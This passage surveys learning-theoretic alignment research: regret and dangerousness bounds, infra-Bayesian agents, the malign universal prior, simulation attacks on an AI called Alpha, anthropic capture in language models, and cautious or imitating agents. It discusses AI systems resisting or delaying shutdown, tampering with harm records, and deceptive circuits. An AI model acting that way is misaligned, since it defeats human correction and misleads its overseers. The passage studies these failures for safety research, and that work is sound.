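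Real users also change their minds in ways that don't follow Bayes' rule. Kosoy therefore treats the user at each moment as a separate player in a game, with their own beliefs and reward function. The AI should follow an equilibrium policy of this game. It can then distinguish a user who learns more about what they want from a user whose wants change. The AI has an incentive to encourage the first kind of change and avoid the second, which is part of what Wei Dai asked for when he worried about AI corrupting people's values.

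The proposal relies on the AI modeling the user's beliefs accurately. Kosoy points out that if those beliefs are too complex, the regret bound guarantees nothing. An AI might then understand the user well enough to cause a catastrophe but not well enough to know that it shouldn't.

### No worse than leaving the AI off

To deal with this, Kosoy proposed a second requirement, a limit on what she calls dangerousness. It compares the AI with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. Suppose some event S happens later, and from then on the best policy by the user's lights takes over. The dangerousness of the AI with respect to S is

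D(S) = E[U | baseline until S] − E[U | AI until S]

where U is the total value to the user. If D(S) is zero or negative, the user loses nothing by running the AI until S. Kosoy wants D(S) to be small for every possible S that the AI could observe.

For example, suppose a farmer has a field for 1,000 days, and a much better AI will arrive on day 100. If the farmer leaves the field alone until then, the better AI can earn 5 points a day for 900 days, or 4,500 points. The present AI could earn 1 point a day by growing a crop that ruins the soil, after which the better AI could earn only 3 points a day. The total would then be 100 + 2,700 = 2,800 points, so the present AI's dangerousness is 4,500 - 2,800 = 1,700. If the farmer only compared 1,000 days of this crop with 1,000 days of leaving the field alone, the present AI would seem to be 1,000 points ahead. The comparison needs S to account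 for the opportunities that the present AI has destroyed.

An AI that does nothing useful can pass this test. Kosoy considers that an advantage, because developers could show that an AI is safe without showing that it is competent. They could use learning methods that nobody fully understands, as long as the AI produces a proof that each action is safe and a simple program checks the proof.

A limit on dangerousness also restricts how an AI can respond to shutdown. If the baseline is to comply and the user believes shutdown is right, an AI that harmed the user to stay on would cause a permanent loss, while one that only delayed shutdown would lose a little value each day. Low dangerousness therefore allows a short delay at most, whereas the AI in the off-switch game can refuse to shut down if it is sure enough that it is right.

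Kosoy thinks such a limit may be achievable because an AI can check its model of the user without relying on a prior over what the user believes. It draws questions at random from a fixed set, predicts the answers, and checks how often it is right. If it does well, it has statistical evidence about its accuracy on questions of that kind, and if not, it can follow the baseline. One reason for doubt, she says, is that an AI can learn that a user endorses a plan but can't establish that no counterargument would change the user's mind.

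The three proposals make different assumptions about the prior and the person:

| Proposal | Assumptions about the prior | Assumptions about the person | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative reinforcement learning | It covers finitely many hypotheses, including the true one | The adviser never enters a trap and sometimes takes a best action | Theorem: regret approaches zero as the AI plans further ahead, and handovers become rare |
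| Dialogic reinforcement learning | It includes an accurate model of the user's beliefs | Most questions are fairly safe to ask, and the user's beliefs don't change too fast | Sketch: the AI does nearly as well as the user's beliefs allow |
| Dangerousness bound | It marks the baseline as fairly safe, but may lack an accurate model of the user | The same as for dialogic reinforcement learning | Sketch: running the AI is not much worse than leaving it off |

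### Who knows where the traps are?

Shah objected that mathematical results of this kind have to assume that either the user or the AI already knows about any traps. Otherwise they would contradict the no-free-lunch theorems. Delegative reinforcement learning clearly makes this assumption, since its adviser avoids every trap.

Kosoy answers that a bound on subjective regret shows that running the AI is close to the best choice the user could make, given what the user believes, but doesn't guarantee that the AI will never enter a trap. Shah accepted this. The user may still fall into a trap that nobody knew about.

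The AI also needs a way to learn about the user before it does anything irreversible. Kosoy expects the prior to guarantee that certain actions are safe in the short term, such as doing nothing to the environment or asking suitably filtered questions. The prior would exclude hypotheses under which the AI must act at once, without consulting the user. She relies on the same guarantee to keep the AI from coming to believe it is in a simulation.

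The AI's questions need filtering because it could choose one for its effect on the user. Kosoy's filter is quantilization, in which the AI picks at random from the best few percent of a set of ordinary questions instead of searching for the best one. If one ordinary question in a million is harmful and the AI picks from the top 1%, the chance of a harmful question rises to at most one in 10,000.

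In the lever problem, the AI loses 1 point out of 1,000 by spending a day asking. But if there were a third world in which everything ended unless the AI pulled a lever within an hour, waiting would be a trap too. Assuming that doing nothing is safe seems reasonable for an AI that gives advice, but not for one that controls a patient's ventilator. The designers of the second AI would have to find a different baseline.

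A regret bound is meant to show that a particular learning method would work if the bound's assumptions were realistic. Kosoy grants that it can't show whether they are, and she would check them using common sense, physics, cognitive science and experiments.

### When the prior keeps an agent from learning

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed how badly an agent can behave when it acts optimally under its prior. They studied AIXI, which takes the action with the highest expected reward under a prior over all computer programs. The weight each program gets in that prior depends on the choice of programming language.

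Leike and Hutter proved that, for any computable policy, there is a programming language for defining AIXI's prior that makes AIXI follow the policy, as long as the expected future reward from following it stays above some small positive amount. The prior they construct gives a large weight to the hypothesis that the world is normal until the agent departs from the policy, after which the agent never gets any reward.

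For example, suppose an agent gets 0.2 points a day for sitting still and would in fact get 1 point a day for moving. It starts out 90% sure that moving would end all reward forever, so it expects 0.1 points a day from moving and sits still. Both hypotheses predict the same reward for sitting still, so it stays 90% sure however long it waits. Its regret is 0.08 points a day when averaged over its own prior, but its actual regret is 0.8 points a day.

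The hypothesis class here contains the truth, and the agent predicts its observations well. Sitting still gives the lowest possible expected regret under the agent's prior. More data doesn't help, because the agent never takes the action that would reveal its mistake. A sane adviser could help, because it would sometimes move when the agent handed over control, and the agent would see that nothing terrible happened.

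Leike and Hutter also considered Pareto optimality, a standard that doesn't depend on the prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment in a class and better in at least one. They proved that every policy is Pareto optimal if the class contains all computable environments, so the standard doesn't help in choosing between policies.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

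A different problem arises when the hypothesis class leaves out the truth. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a reason to expect this omission when learners interact. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class, and each looks for a strategy that does well against everything in that class. Such a strategy may lie outside the class. In that case, if Alice's strategy is inside the class, Bob's must be outside it, so Alice's assumption about him is false. An AI and a person who try to predict each other may be in the same position.

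Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, drops the requirement that a hypothesis describe everything. A hypothesis specifies a set of probability distributions and makes no claim about which of them applies. Technically this is a credal set, which is closed and convex, so it includes every mixture of its members. The agent values an action by its worst expected reward over the set, and chooses the action for which this is highest:

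V = max_x min_P E_P[r(x, y)]

Here x is the action, y is the outcome, r is the reward, and P ranges over the distributions that the hypothesis allows for x.

For example, a delivery robot can take a tunnel that is worth 6 points a trip or a bridge that is worth between 4 and 10, depending on traffic. The robot does not know how the traffic behaves. A Bayesian robot would need a probability for every possible pattern of traffic, and it could become confident in a false one. An infra-Bayesian robot assumes only that the bridge is worth at least 4 and takes the tunnel.

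In this setting, regret over T rounds is TV minus the expected total reward, where V comes from the true hypothesis. This standard is easier to meet than the usual one. If the bridge is worth 9 points on every trip, a robot that always takes the tunnel gives up 3 points a trip but has no regret relative to the hypothesis that the bridge is worth at least 4. If the class also includes the true hypothesis that the bridge is worth at least 8, a good learner has to find this out and average at least 8. The designers still have to choose the class, and an uninformative hypothesis gives only a weak guarantee even if it is true.

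Infra-Bayesian agents can also use ordinary probabilities where there is a good basis for them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this ordinary uncertainty from Knightian uncertainty, where nobody has grounds for choosing a prior. The paper's agent averages over ordinary uncertainty and assumes the worst about Knightian uncertainty. If it has no Knightian uncertainty, it behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

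When the agent updates, it also records the value it would have received in cases its observations have ruled out. Otherwise, the worst case could change after an observation and make the agent abandon a plan it had good reason to choose.

Aryal and colleagues describe their agent as the first working example of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. They report that it has lower worst-case regret than classical agents in an environment with Knightian uncertainty. It also makes the best choice in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second box behind. But the agent works only on problems in which its actions don't change the situation it faces next, so these tests don't show how it would handle traps.

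An agent that assumes the worst still doesn't know where a trap is. In the lever problem, an agent with Knightian uncertainty about the two worlds would toss a coin, because that guarantees an expected 500 points in either world. If it would lose 100,000 points by pulling the wrong lever, it would pull neither. It would still need advice to do better.

### Priors a computer can use

A prior over all computer programs is very rich, but no computer can calculate its posterior exactly. Kosoy is looking for priors that are rich enough for general intelligence and narrow enough for efficient algorithms. She thinks the same kind of prior would serve both capability and safety, because an AI powerful enough to be dangerous has to model people anyway, so modeling its adviser isn't much harder. The critic who raised the paperclip example doubted this and expected a realistic prior to contain many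 more hypotheses for capable behavior than for behavior that is both safe and capable.

Kosoy calls an algorithm weakly feasible if its running time is at most polynomial in the number of hypotheses, states or actions, and strongly feasible if it is at most polynomial in the length of a hypothesis's description. The delegative algorithm checks its hypotheses one by one. An algorithm that has to do this is far too slow to use when descriptions are 100 bits long, even though it is weakly feasible, because there are about 10³⁰ such hypotheses.

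Researchers have strong feasibility results only for fairly simple hypothesis classes. Kosoy sees no reason in principle why such results couldn't go much further, and expects theory to catch up with practice. Shah is more pessimistic. He thinks results covering vision or language would have to include a description of the messy real world, which seems infeasible to him. Kosoy replied that a very abstract description might be enough. For example, theorists could prove that a neural network efficiently learns any function that is smooth in a certain sense, and others could investigate whether real tasks are smooth in that sense.

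Kosoy's recent work starts with much simpler problems. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), she combined bandit problems with credal sets and proved regret bounds, but left open when an efficient algorithm could achieve them. In 2025, she and Appel published *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* in the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research.

Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for one class of these problems in October 2026. In this class, each hypothesis fixes certain linear relationships between the action and the average outcome, and an adversary chooses everything else. For example, a café's opening hours might determine how many drinks it sells on average but not how many of them are tea. The owner has to learn this relationship while assuming that customers will buy whichever drink earns the least.

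A simple version of the algorithm repeats one action for n rounds and averages the outcomes to reduce noise. It keeps a set of possible average outcomes and enlarges the set when an average falls outside it. If the set doesn't cover some action, the algorithm tries that action next. Otherwise, it picks the action with the best worst case. Its regret over T rounds is about n + T/√n, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million rounds, n = 10,000 gives a regret of about 20,000 points. The main algorithm runs in polynomial time and reduces regret to about √T, or 1,000 points for a million rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

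Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small extensions of the problem are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve them in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their result is a long way from a prior for general intelligence, and they call it a small step towards solving alignment. It also doesn't address traps, because each round of a bandit problem starts afresh.

Kosoy's candidate for a complete alignment method is Physicalist Superimitation, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes as a hypothesized protocol for learning a user's values and acting on them. A later note, *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, says that the program has more open problems ready to work on than researchers available. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding request from Kosoy, sought money to hire a third researcher for her group but raised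 nothing.

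## Hostile hypotheses inside very broad priors

Leike and Hutter's agent, AIXI, has a prior over all computer programs. If any program describes the world correctly, AIXI's hypothesis class includes it, so the class is never too narrow in the way it was for the person who wanted pears. But some of the programs describe worlds that contain agents with their own aims. Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that such agents could influence the predictions of anyone who uses this prior.

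### Weighing programs by length

AIXI's prior is a version of the universal prior, also known as the Solomonoff prior after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. To define it, one picks a programming language and writes every program as a string of bits. In Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), the best-known exposition of Christiano's argument, each program gets a weight that depends only on its length. A program p with |p| bits has the weight 2^(−|p|), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The prior probability that the data begin with the string x is then

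M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum covers every program whose output begins with x. A program that is 10 bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. Running time makes no difference.

The bound on logarithmic loss for Bayesian learners applies here too. If a 600-bit program produces the data, the learner's total loss is at most 600 bits. Every time the learner assigns a probability below 50% to what happens, it loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most 600 times, even over billions of predictions.

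But the bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. Suppose only two programs still fit the data, the true one and another that is 10 bits shorter. As long as they make the same predictions, the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 in favor of the shorter one. When they disagree, the learner gives the true outcome a probability of about 0.1%. It loses only 10 bits before discarding the wrong program, but that prediction may have been the most important one.

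### How a civilization could influence a prediction

A hostile hypothesis, called "malign" in the literature, predicts well until an error would serve some agent it describes. Christiano's argument for expecting such hypotheses starts from the fact that a short program can do very complicated things if it runs long enough. For example, the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a simulated world of square cells, fit in a few lines of code, yet patterns of cells can carry out any computation. Some short programs may therefore simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves.

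A civilization in one of these universes might work out that people in other universes make decisions using the universal prior. It can't send them a message, but the prior includes a program that simulates the civilization's universe and outputs the data at some easily described place there. The civilization can control the program's predictions by controlling what appears in that place. It might do this to gain resources in other universes, or because it has moral views about what should happen in them.

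The civilization has to copy the real data correctly at first, or its program will lose its weight. It can then wait for a prediction that affects an important decision. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a use of the universal prior where this could happen. People give a learner a sensor's data and ask it to predict the next bits, which will come from a person who spends a year thinking in a sealed room. The prediction tells them now what that person would conclude in a year. If a hostile program controls the prediction, the people get the civilization's advice instead and may act on it long before the person leaves the room.

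For this to work, the hostile programs need more weight than the honest one. The honest program has to describe the laws of our universe and then specify where the sensor is in it. The hostile program doesn't have to describe our laws, because the civilization can work out that universes like ours exist. But the civilization has to divide its influence among all the data streams it would like to control, and giving ours a small share lowers the hostile program's weight just as making the program longer would. The following numbers are invented.

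| Cost in bits | Honest program | Hostile program |
|---|---|---|
| The civilization's universe and the place where it writes | 0 | 100 |
| Picking out our universe | 400 | 400 |
| Picking out our sensor within it | 200 | 50 |
| Total | 600 | 550 |

The civilization needs 150 fewer bits to specify the sensor because it can ignore the vast majority of places and times, where nobody is using the universal prior to decide anything important. The honest program can't ignore them. With these figures, the hostile program has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times the weight of the honest one. If specifying the civilization's universe took 200 bits instead of 100, the honest program would have 2⁵⁰ times the weight of the hostile one. Nobody knows the real figures, so the argument makes it plausible that hostile programs dominate but doesn't prove it.

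### Alpha and Beta

In her review of Christiano's definition of alignment, Kosoy applied the argument to an AI that acts. Alpha is a superhuman AI that is trying to help its user, and Beta is an agent in one of the hypotheses in Alpha's prior. Under this hypothesis, Alpha is in a simulation that Beta controls. The simulation looks exactly like the real Earth for a while, so Alpha's observations never count against the hypothesis, and Alpha comes to believe it. The hypothesis predicts that, at a moment Beta has chosen, the simulation will diverge from Earth in a way that gives Alpha a reason to do something irreversible. Alpha then does it on the real Earth, with a result that is good for Beta and disastrous for the user.

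Kosoy sees two ways to describe Alpha. Perhaps its motives are bad, since it is running a computation that contains a malicious agent, and that agent determines what Alpha does. Or Alpha has good motives and was innocently tricked. She thinks a definition of motivation might settle this, but only if the definition depends in complicated ways on what happens inside Alpha.

The examples Christiano gave Wei Dai don't settle it either. Unlike the AI that secretly plots to kill everyone, Alpha isn't hiding anything, and it may sincerely expect the user to be pleased. But if Alpha is more like the person connected to a dangerous oracle, it stops being aligned when Beta's hypothesis takes over its decisions. Christiano has also said that even AIXI doesn't seem to be trying to do just one thing, since it can spend a lot of effort on something other than its reward.

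Kosoy gives another example in which the difficulty is worse. Suppose an AI's hypotheses contain a symbol for "true reward", defined as whatever the user truly wants, and the AI maximizes the expected true reward. This AI could do anything unless its prior contains specific assumptions about the true reward, such as how it relates to what the user says. Yet one could still call the AI intent-aligned and treat any harm it does as an honest mistake. Without a suitable prior, calling either AI intent-aligned gives the user little protection.

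Shah doubted that Beta's attack was likely. He said the first very capable AIs might not think about simulations, or a convincing enough hypothesis might be impossible to construct. He saw no reason to consider the attack more likely than an AI that simply pursues goals people don't share. Kosoy replied that an unlikely risk can still be urgent if the harm is great and a solution might take a long time, and that people had already thought about this one for a while without finding an easy answer. That is a reason to study the problem, but it doesn't show that the attack is more likely than the failure Shah compared it to.

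### Can a program outwit the learner that runs it?

The writer nostalgebraist raised a more basic doubt in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so the civilization, which exists inside a computer program, can't calculate the prior it is trying to influence. A practical learner would use an approximation, but the civilization would still have less computing power than the learner. For example, a learner that ran every program of 100 bits would need about 10³⁰ times as much computation as one of those programs. The argument works only if understanding the prior well enough to influence it takes far less computation than using it.

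In a reply to nostalgebraist, a commenter accepts that a hostile hypothesis has to run a more efficient algorithm than the learner, but argues that such gaps are very common because almost any problem can be solved by many algorithms that differ enormously in efficiency. This point seems right. For example, a spammer can learn to get past a mail filter without being able to run it. But the civilization also has to predict our data almost perfectly for a long time and recognize an important decision when it arises. It isn't obvious that it could do all this with a tiny fraction of the learner's computing power.

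If the civilization uses a similar approximation to make its own decisions, hostile programs inside that approximation could influence the civilization, which influences us. The same could happen at each deeper layer. nostalgebraist asks whether the effects of these layers converge at all.

### A sound inference or an attack

Another objection accepts that the universal prior would favor these hypotheses but denies that this is a fault. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) describes Cole Wyeth's earlier view that favoring them is correct reasoning. On that view, if the prior gives a high probability to being in a simulation whose owners will interfere, we should take that possibility seriously too, and the prior hasn't been attacked. Wyeth changed his mind somewhat after a conference on agent foundations.

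The objection is weaker when the AI's prior differs from the user's. Alpha's action may be the best on average over the universal prior, with expected regret close to zero. But the user may not accept that prior, and if the Earth isn't a simulation, the user suffers the full loss. The agent that sat still because it believed moving would end all reward was in a similar position.

Another response is to change how the AI acts on its beliefs rather than the beliefs themselves. A commenter on Wyeth's post suggests that the problem may have more to do with decision theory than with prediction, since an agent can refuse to do what a hostile simulator wants. Suppose Alpha estimates that there are 999 simulated copies of it for every real one, and that an action gains 2 points in a simulation but loses the user 1,000 points on the real Earth. Averaged over all the copies, the action is worth 0.999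 × 2 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about +1 point, so Alpha takes it. If Alpha counted only what happens on the real Earth, the action would be worth −0.001 × 1,000, or −1 point, and Alpha would refuse.

This could protect an agent from bribes and threats, provided it can tell which of its hypotheses are simulations. It does not help a learner that only predicts what the person in the sealed room would conclude, because that learner has no offers to refuse and its prediction is still wrong.

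David Matolcsi thinks Christiano's argument doesn't need the universal prior. In the title of his essay, he calls it "a special case of a simpler argument". *Malign Prior Arguments*, a page edited by abramdemski and last updated in February 2026, lists the essay among the main contributions to the debate. In the simpler argument, if many simulated copies of an AI see what the real one sees, an AI that reasons well may conclude that it is probably one of the copies. The calculation with 999 copies didn't use program lengths. If Matolcsi is right, replacing the universal prior with a more practical one won't remove the danger, though the danger then depends on how many simulations the AI expects to exist. Charlie Steiner, by contrast, accepts in the title of his reply to Xu that the prior is malign but says this is "not a big deal".

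### Predictors that think they are in a simulation

Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn and colleagues discuss a version of the problem for language models in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They treat a language model as a predictor of observations and consider how people could get useful work out of it by giving it the right prompt. One danger they describe is anthropic capture, in which the model comes to believe that a simulator controls what it observes. ("Anthropic" here refers to reasoning about one's place among possible observers and has nothing to do with the company.)

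For example, someone might ask a model to continue a document that begins like an AI safety paper from ten years in the future. If the model assigns high probability to the document coming from the real future, it will predict what researchers will write. If it instead assigns high probability to a hostile AI simulating all of its input, it will predict what that AI would put in the paper. A more detailed prompt may not help, since a simulator could include the same details.

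The hostile AI in this example could live in our own future and run simulations of our time, instead of living in a strange universe with short laws. Evidence that powerful AI is coming would make this seem more likely, and the model's training data contain plenty of discussion of that prospect.

It is uncertain whether any of this applies to real neural networks. Training starts from a single network and adjusts its parameters little by little, rather than listing programs and weighing them by length. A hostile hypothesis would have to form in those parameters through small changes that each improve the network's predictions or at least don't hurt them. A network also does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so it can't simulate the history of a universe. When several networks would be equally accurate, the one that training produces depends on its inductive bias.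 *How likely are malign priors over objectives* acknowledges that researchers don't understand this bias very well.

These are good reasons to doubt that Christiano's civilizations will appear in a trained network. They are weaker reasons to doubt that anthropic capture will occur, because it requires only a model that reasons well about its own situation.

### Excluding simulations

The most direct remedy is to give simulation hypotheses no weight. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* calls this an "atheist prior". Designers would need to know which hypotheses to exclude, and Kosoy proposes a field of study called metacosmology to find out. It would investigate which simple mathematical laws produce universes with intelligent life, what the inhabitants would want, and what resources they would have. Researchers could then work out how likely various simulators are.

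Kosoy warns that an atheist prior might be very difficult to achieve in practice. The research could also be dangerous, because people who understood potential simulators could become targets for blackmail and would have to commit in advance not to give in. The threat that potential simulators pose through an AI depends on how much the AI knows about metacosmology, so a superintelligent AI might create the problem by working the subject out for itself.

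There is also no general test for whether a program contains a simulator. No algorithm can even decide, for every program, whether it will stop. A filter that removed every suspicious-looking program would probably remove the true one too, since our own universe contains agents who run simulations. An AI that assigned exactly zero probability to being in a simulation would be wrong whenever its developers tested it in one, and no evidence could correct it.

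Kosoy traces the trouble to the way an agent like AIXI reasons from its own point of view, and disagrees that it comes from an odd feature of the universal prior. For such an agent, a hypothesis about the real world has to include the rules that connect the world to the agent's observations. These rules, which pick out the sensor in the table, can take many bits to describe. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, her extension of infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis describes the universe without taking any point of view, and the agent asks which computations the universe is running. The true hypothesis no longer needs the extra bits for those rules, though that alone doesn't prove that every hostile hypothesis will have less weight. The theory also has the strange consequence that an agent can't prefer that a computation not run. Such an agent would have trouble objecting to mindcrime, the problem that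 Wei Dai raised.

### Charging for computation

Simulating a universe takes an enormous amount of computation, so another remedy is to penalize slow programs. One common penalty adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length, which means that doubling the running time halves the program's prior weight.

Suppose that simulating either universe in the table takes 10¹²⁰ steps, which adds about 400 bits. The hostile program's total is now 950 bits and the honest one's is 1,000. A rough statistical model of the sensor might be 700 bits long and take 10¹⁸ steps, for a total of 760 bits, so it starts with more weight than either. But the rough model makes errors. Once its loss from them exceeds the hostile program's loss by 190 bits, the two have equal weight, and after that the hostile program has more. The honest program's total is still 50 bits higher than the hostile program's,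 because the penalty is the same for both universes.

A strict time limit would exclude both universes. In another comment on Wyeth's post, a reader describes a learner that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. It loses at most K bits more than any predictor within those limits, where K is the length of that predictor's program. But the designers give up the breadth that made the universal prior attractive, because the guarantee no longer covers the truth if the truth takes too long to compute.

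A time limit doesn't exclude every hostile hypothesis either. A program could describe a single clever agent directly, without simulating the universe the agent came from. Such a program would be longer but much faster. A circuit's size reflects how much computation it does, since each step needs its own component. Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that, under certain assumptions, even the smallest circuit that can do some tasks would be deceptive.

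A learner that only had to imitate a person could also use a much narrower hypothesis class. Kosoy points out that, with enough computing power, a human mind could be realizable for a learner that could not represent the whole world. The imitation could then reason about the world as well as the person does. But she doesn't expect such a system to become superhuman easily, apart from gains such as running the imitation faster or always imitating the person on a good day.

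### Keeping questions safe

Shah asked why Kosoy's regret bounds wouldn't fail in the same way, since an AI with such a guarantee could also believe in Beta. Kosoy's answer relies on her prior, which guarantees short-term safe actions, so Beta's hypothesis can't create an emergency in which Alpha has to act before it can ask.

Alpha asks the user before it does anything irreversible. If Beta's hypothesis predicts that the user will say yes, and the real user says no, Alpha has strong evidence that the hypothesis is false. Beta could avoid this by correctly predicting the refusal, but then Alpha wouldn't expect the user to approve, and Beta would gain nothing. Beta could still try to make Alpha think that a harmful action is harmless enough to take without asking, or try to influence the user through the questions. Kosoy's filter is meant to make the second option harder. Her list of 14 features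 also includes a confidence threshold for risky actions and a similar filter on the computations the AI runs.

This approach looks more practical than an atheist prior because the designers only need to exclude worlds where waiting is disastrous, rather than recognize every simulation. But some of those worlds may be real, as with the patient on a ventilator, and a user who has already been manipulated can still say yes.

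## Guarantees from caution across hypotheses

An AI that acts on its most probable hypothesis, or on an average over all of them, can cause a disaster if the true hypothesis has little weight. Some methods require only that the prior give the true hypothesis some weight, and false hypotheses may have much more. With these methods, the AI keeps every hypothesis whose probability passes a threshold. It acts if they all imply the same action, or if the worst outcome any of them predicts is tolerable. Otherwise it asks a person or does nothing.

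Suppose you ask a robot gardener to tidy the flower beds, and it can't tell whether you want only the weeds removed or everything. You want the weeds gone either way, so it pulls them, but it asks before touching the roses. Similarly, Kosoy's delegative algorithm takes an action on its own only if that action is safe under every hypothesis it still considers.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose the true hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.001 and a rival starts with 0.01. Both predict every observation so far equally well, so each update multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and the ratio stays at 1 to 10. Once the data have ruled out every other hypothesis, the true hypothesis has a probability of 1/11 and the rival has 10/11.

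The AI now considers an action that nobody has tried. The action has a 60% chance of causing harm under the true hypothesis and a 0.1% chance under the rival. People will accept a risk of up to 10%.

| Rule | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average over both hypotheses | 5.5% | Act |
| Keep hypotheses with at least a fifth of the leader's weight, and use the worst forecast | 0.1% | Act |
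| Keep hypotheses with at least a twentieth of the leader's weight, and use the worst forecast | 60% | Ask or do nothing |

A cut-off of one fifth excludes the true hypothesis, while a cut-off of one twentieth keeps it. More data of the same kind would not change any of these decisions.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a realistic pair of hypotheses for an AI that learns about harm from records. The first is that the label "harm" means that harm has occurred, and the second is that it means the recording system has registered harm. While the recording system works, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so their relative odds don't change. If the AI considers tampering with the records, only the first hypothesis gives it a reason not to. With a low enough threshold, the AI will probably keep both hypotheses, so it can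 avoid tampering even the first time.

The threshold also has to allow for misleading data, which can temporarily lower the true hypothesis's probability. Bengio and colleagues use a known result that the chance of its posterior ever falling below δ times its prior is at most δ. In the example, with a prior of 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the true hypothesis has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005.

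They explain the result by comparing the inverse of the true hypothesis's posterior probability to a share price, which starts at 1,000 in their example and never rises on average. The price therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20,000. If the chance were higher, you could buy at 1,000, sell if the price reached 20,000, and make a profit on average.

So a threshold of one twentieth worked in the example only because the true hypothesis had only one rival and the data were not misleading. A guarantee that covers any set of rivals needs a far lower threshold.

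### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies this kind of caution to an agent that seeks reward. The agent adds models of the world to a set, starting with the most probable under its posterior, until their total probability exceeds β. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. In the threshold example, the rival alone has about 91% of the posterior probability, so an agent with β = 0.9 would consider only the rival. With β = 0.95, it would also consider the truth.

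Such an agent would rarely try anything new on its own, so it has a mentor, who can be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random from its posterior, and calculates how much reward that mentor would get in that world. If that reward exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

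The theorems assume that the prior gives nonzero weight to both the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that the real rewards never fall below some small positive amount. The list of models can be infinite, and the agent may never see the same situation twice. Under these assumptions, the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and the chance that it asks for help approaches zero.

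The agent can also do better than the mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 point and one worth half a point, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, for example the release of a toxic gas. The chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

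(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true environment. The constant c compares w with the weight of a second hypothesis, under which the world behaves exactly like the true environment until E happens, and then all reward stops forever. Both hypotheses predict the same observations until E happens, so c doesn't change before then. While the agent keeps the second hypothesis, any plan that would cause E at the next step has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or lets the mentor decide.

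Nobody has to tell the agent that E is bad, or even describe E, as long as the agent's models include the gloomy hypothesis for E. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a computer can run within certain limits on time and memory. The theorem then covers any event that a program can detect within similar limits.

Leike and Hutter trapped AIXI by giving a similar hypothesis a large weight in its prior. Here, a small weight on such a hypothesis protects people, and if the hypothesis is false, the mentor can free the agent from it.

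The agent must be much more pessimistic when the truth has a low prior weight. If w is 0.001, c is 0.01, and the designers want at most a 1% chance of failure, they need a β of 0.9999999. If w were 0.5, a β of 0.99995 would be enough. Cohen and Hutter suggest having the mentor choose the first N actions, so that the agent's posterior then acts as a new prior with more weight on the truth. This works well against rival hypotheses that make wrong predictions about what the mentor does. It wouldn't help in the threshold example, where the rival makes the same predictions as the truth until someone takes the dangerous action.

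The theorem does not protect against an event that has already happened once, or one that the mentor causes. It also applies equally to good and bad events, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably never be the first to cure a disease unless the mentor took the decisive step.

### Imitation with questions

Cohen and Hutter prove their performance results only in the limit, which leaves open how long the agent might take to match its mentor. They knew of no finite performance bounds for agents in environments this general, apart from bounds on prediction errors.

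Imitation is an easier problem than seeking reward. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda study an AI that learns to act like a human demonstrator in an environment that never resets. They present their results as the first finite error bounds for an agent in general environments.

The imitator starts with a prior over policies that the demonstrator might be following, and keeps the plausible ones. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

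Suppose a car is learning to imitate a driver who meets an obstacle. One plausible policy brakes 70% of the time and swerves 30%, while another brakes 90% and swerves 10%. The car takes each action with the lower of the two probabilities, so it brakes 70% of the time, swerves 10%, and asks the driver the remaining 20%. If the two policies agreed exactly, it would never ask. The driver's answers are evidence about which policy is right, so the car asks less often as it learns.

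A short calculation shows how this limits unlikely events. As long as the demonstrator's true policy is among the plausible ones, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would. If it asks with probability q, the total chance of any action is at most 1 + q times its chance under the demonstrator. Over many steps, these factors multiply:

P(history | imitator) ≤ P(history | demonstrator) × (1 + q₁) × (1 + q₂) × …

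If the probabilities of asking add up to at most 5 along every path, the product is at most e⁵, or about 148. An accident that has a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrator then has less than a one-in-6,700 chance under the imitator.

The probabilities of events in the environment are the same on both sides of this comparison, so they cancel. The imitator therefore needs a good prior over how the demonstrator behaves, but not over how the world works. This is a big advantage over an agent that has to predict hazards in its environment, such as a toxic gas.

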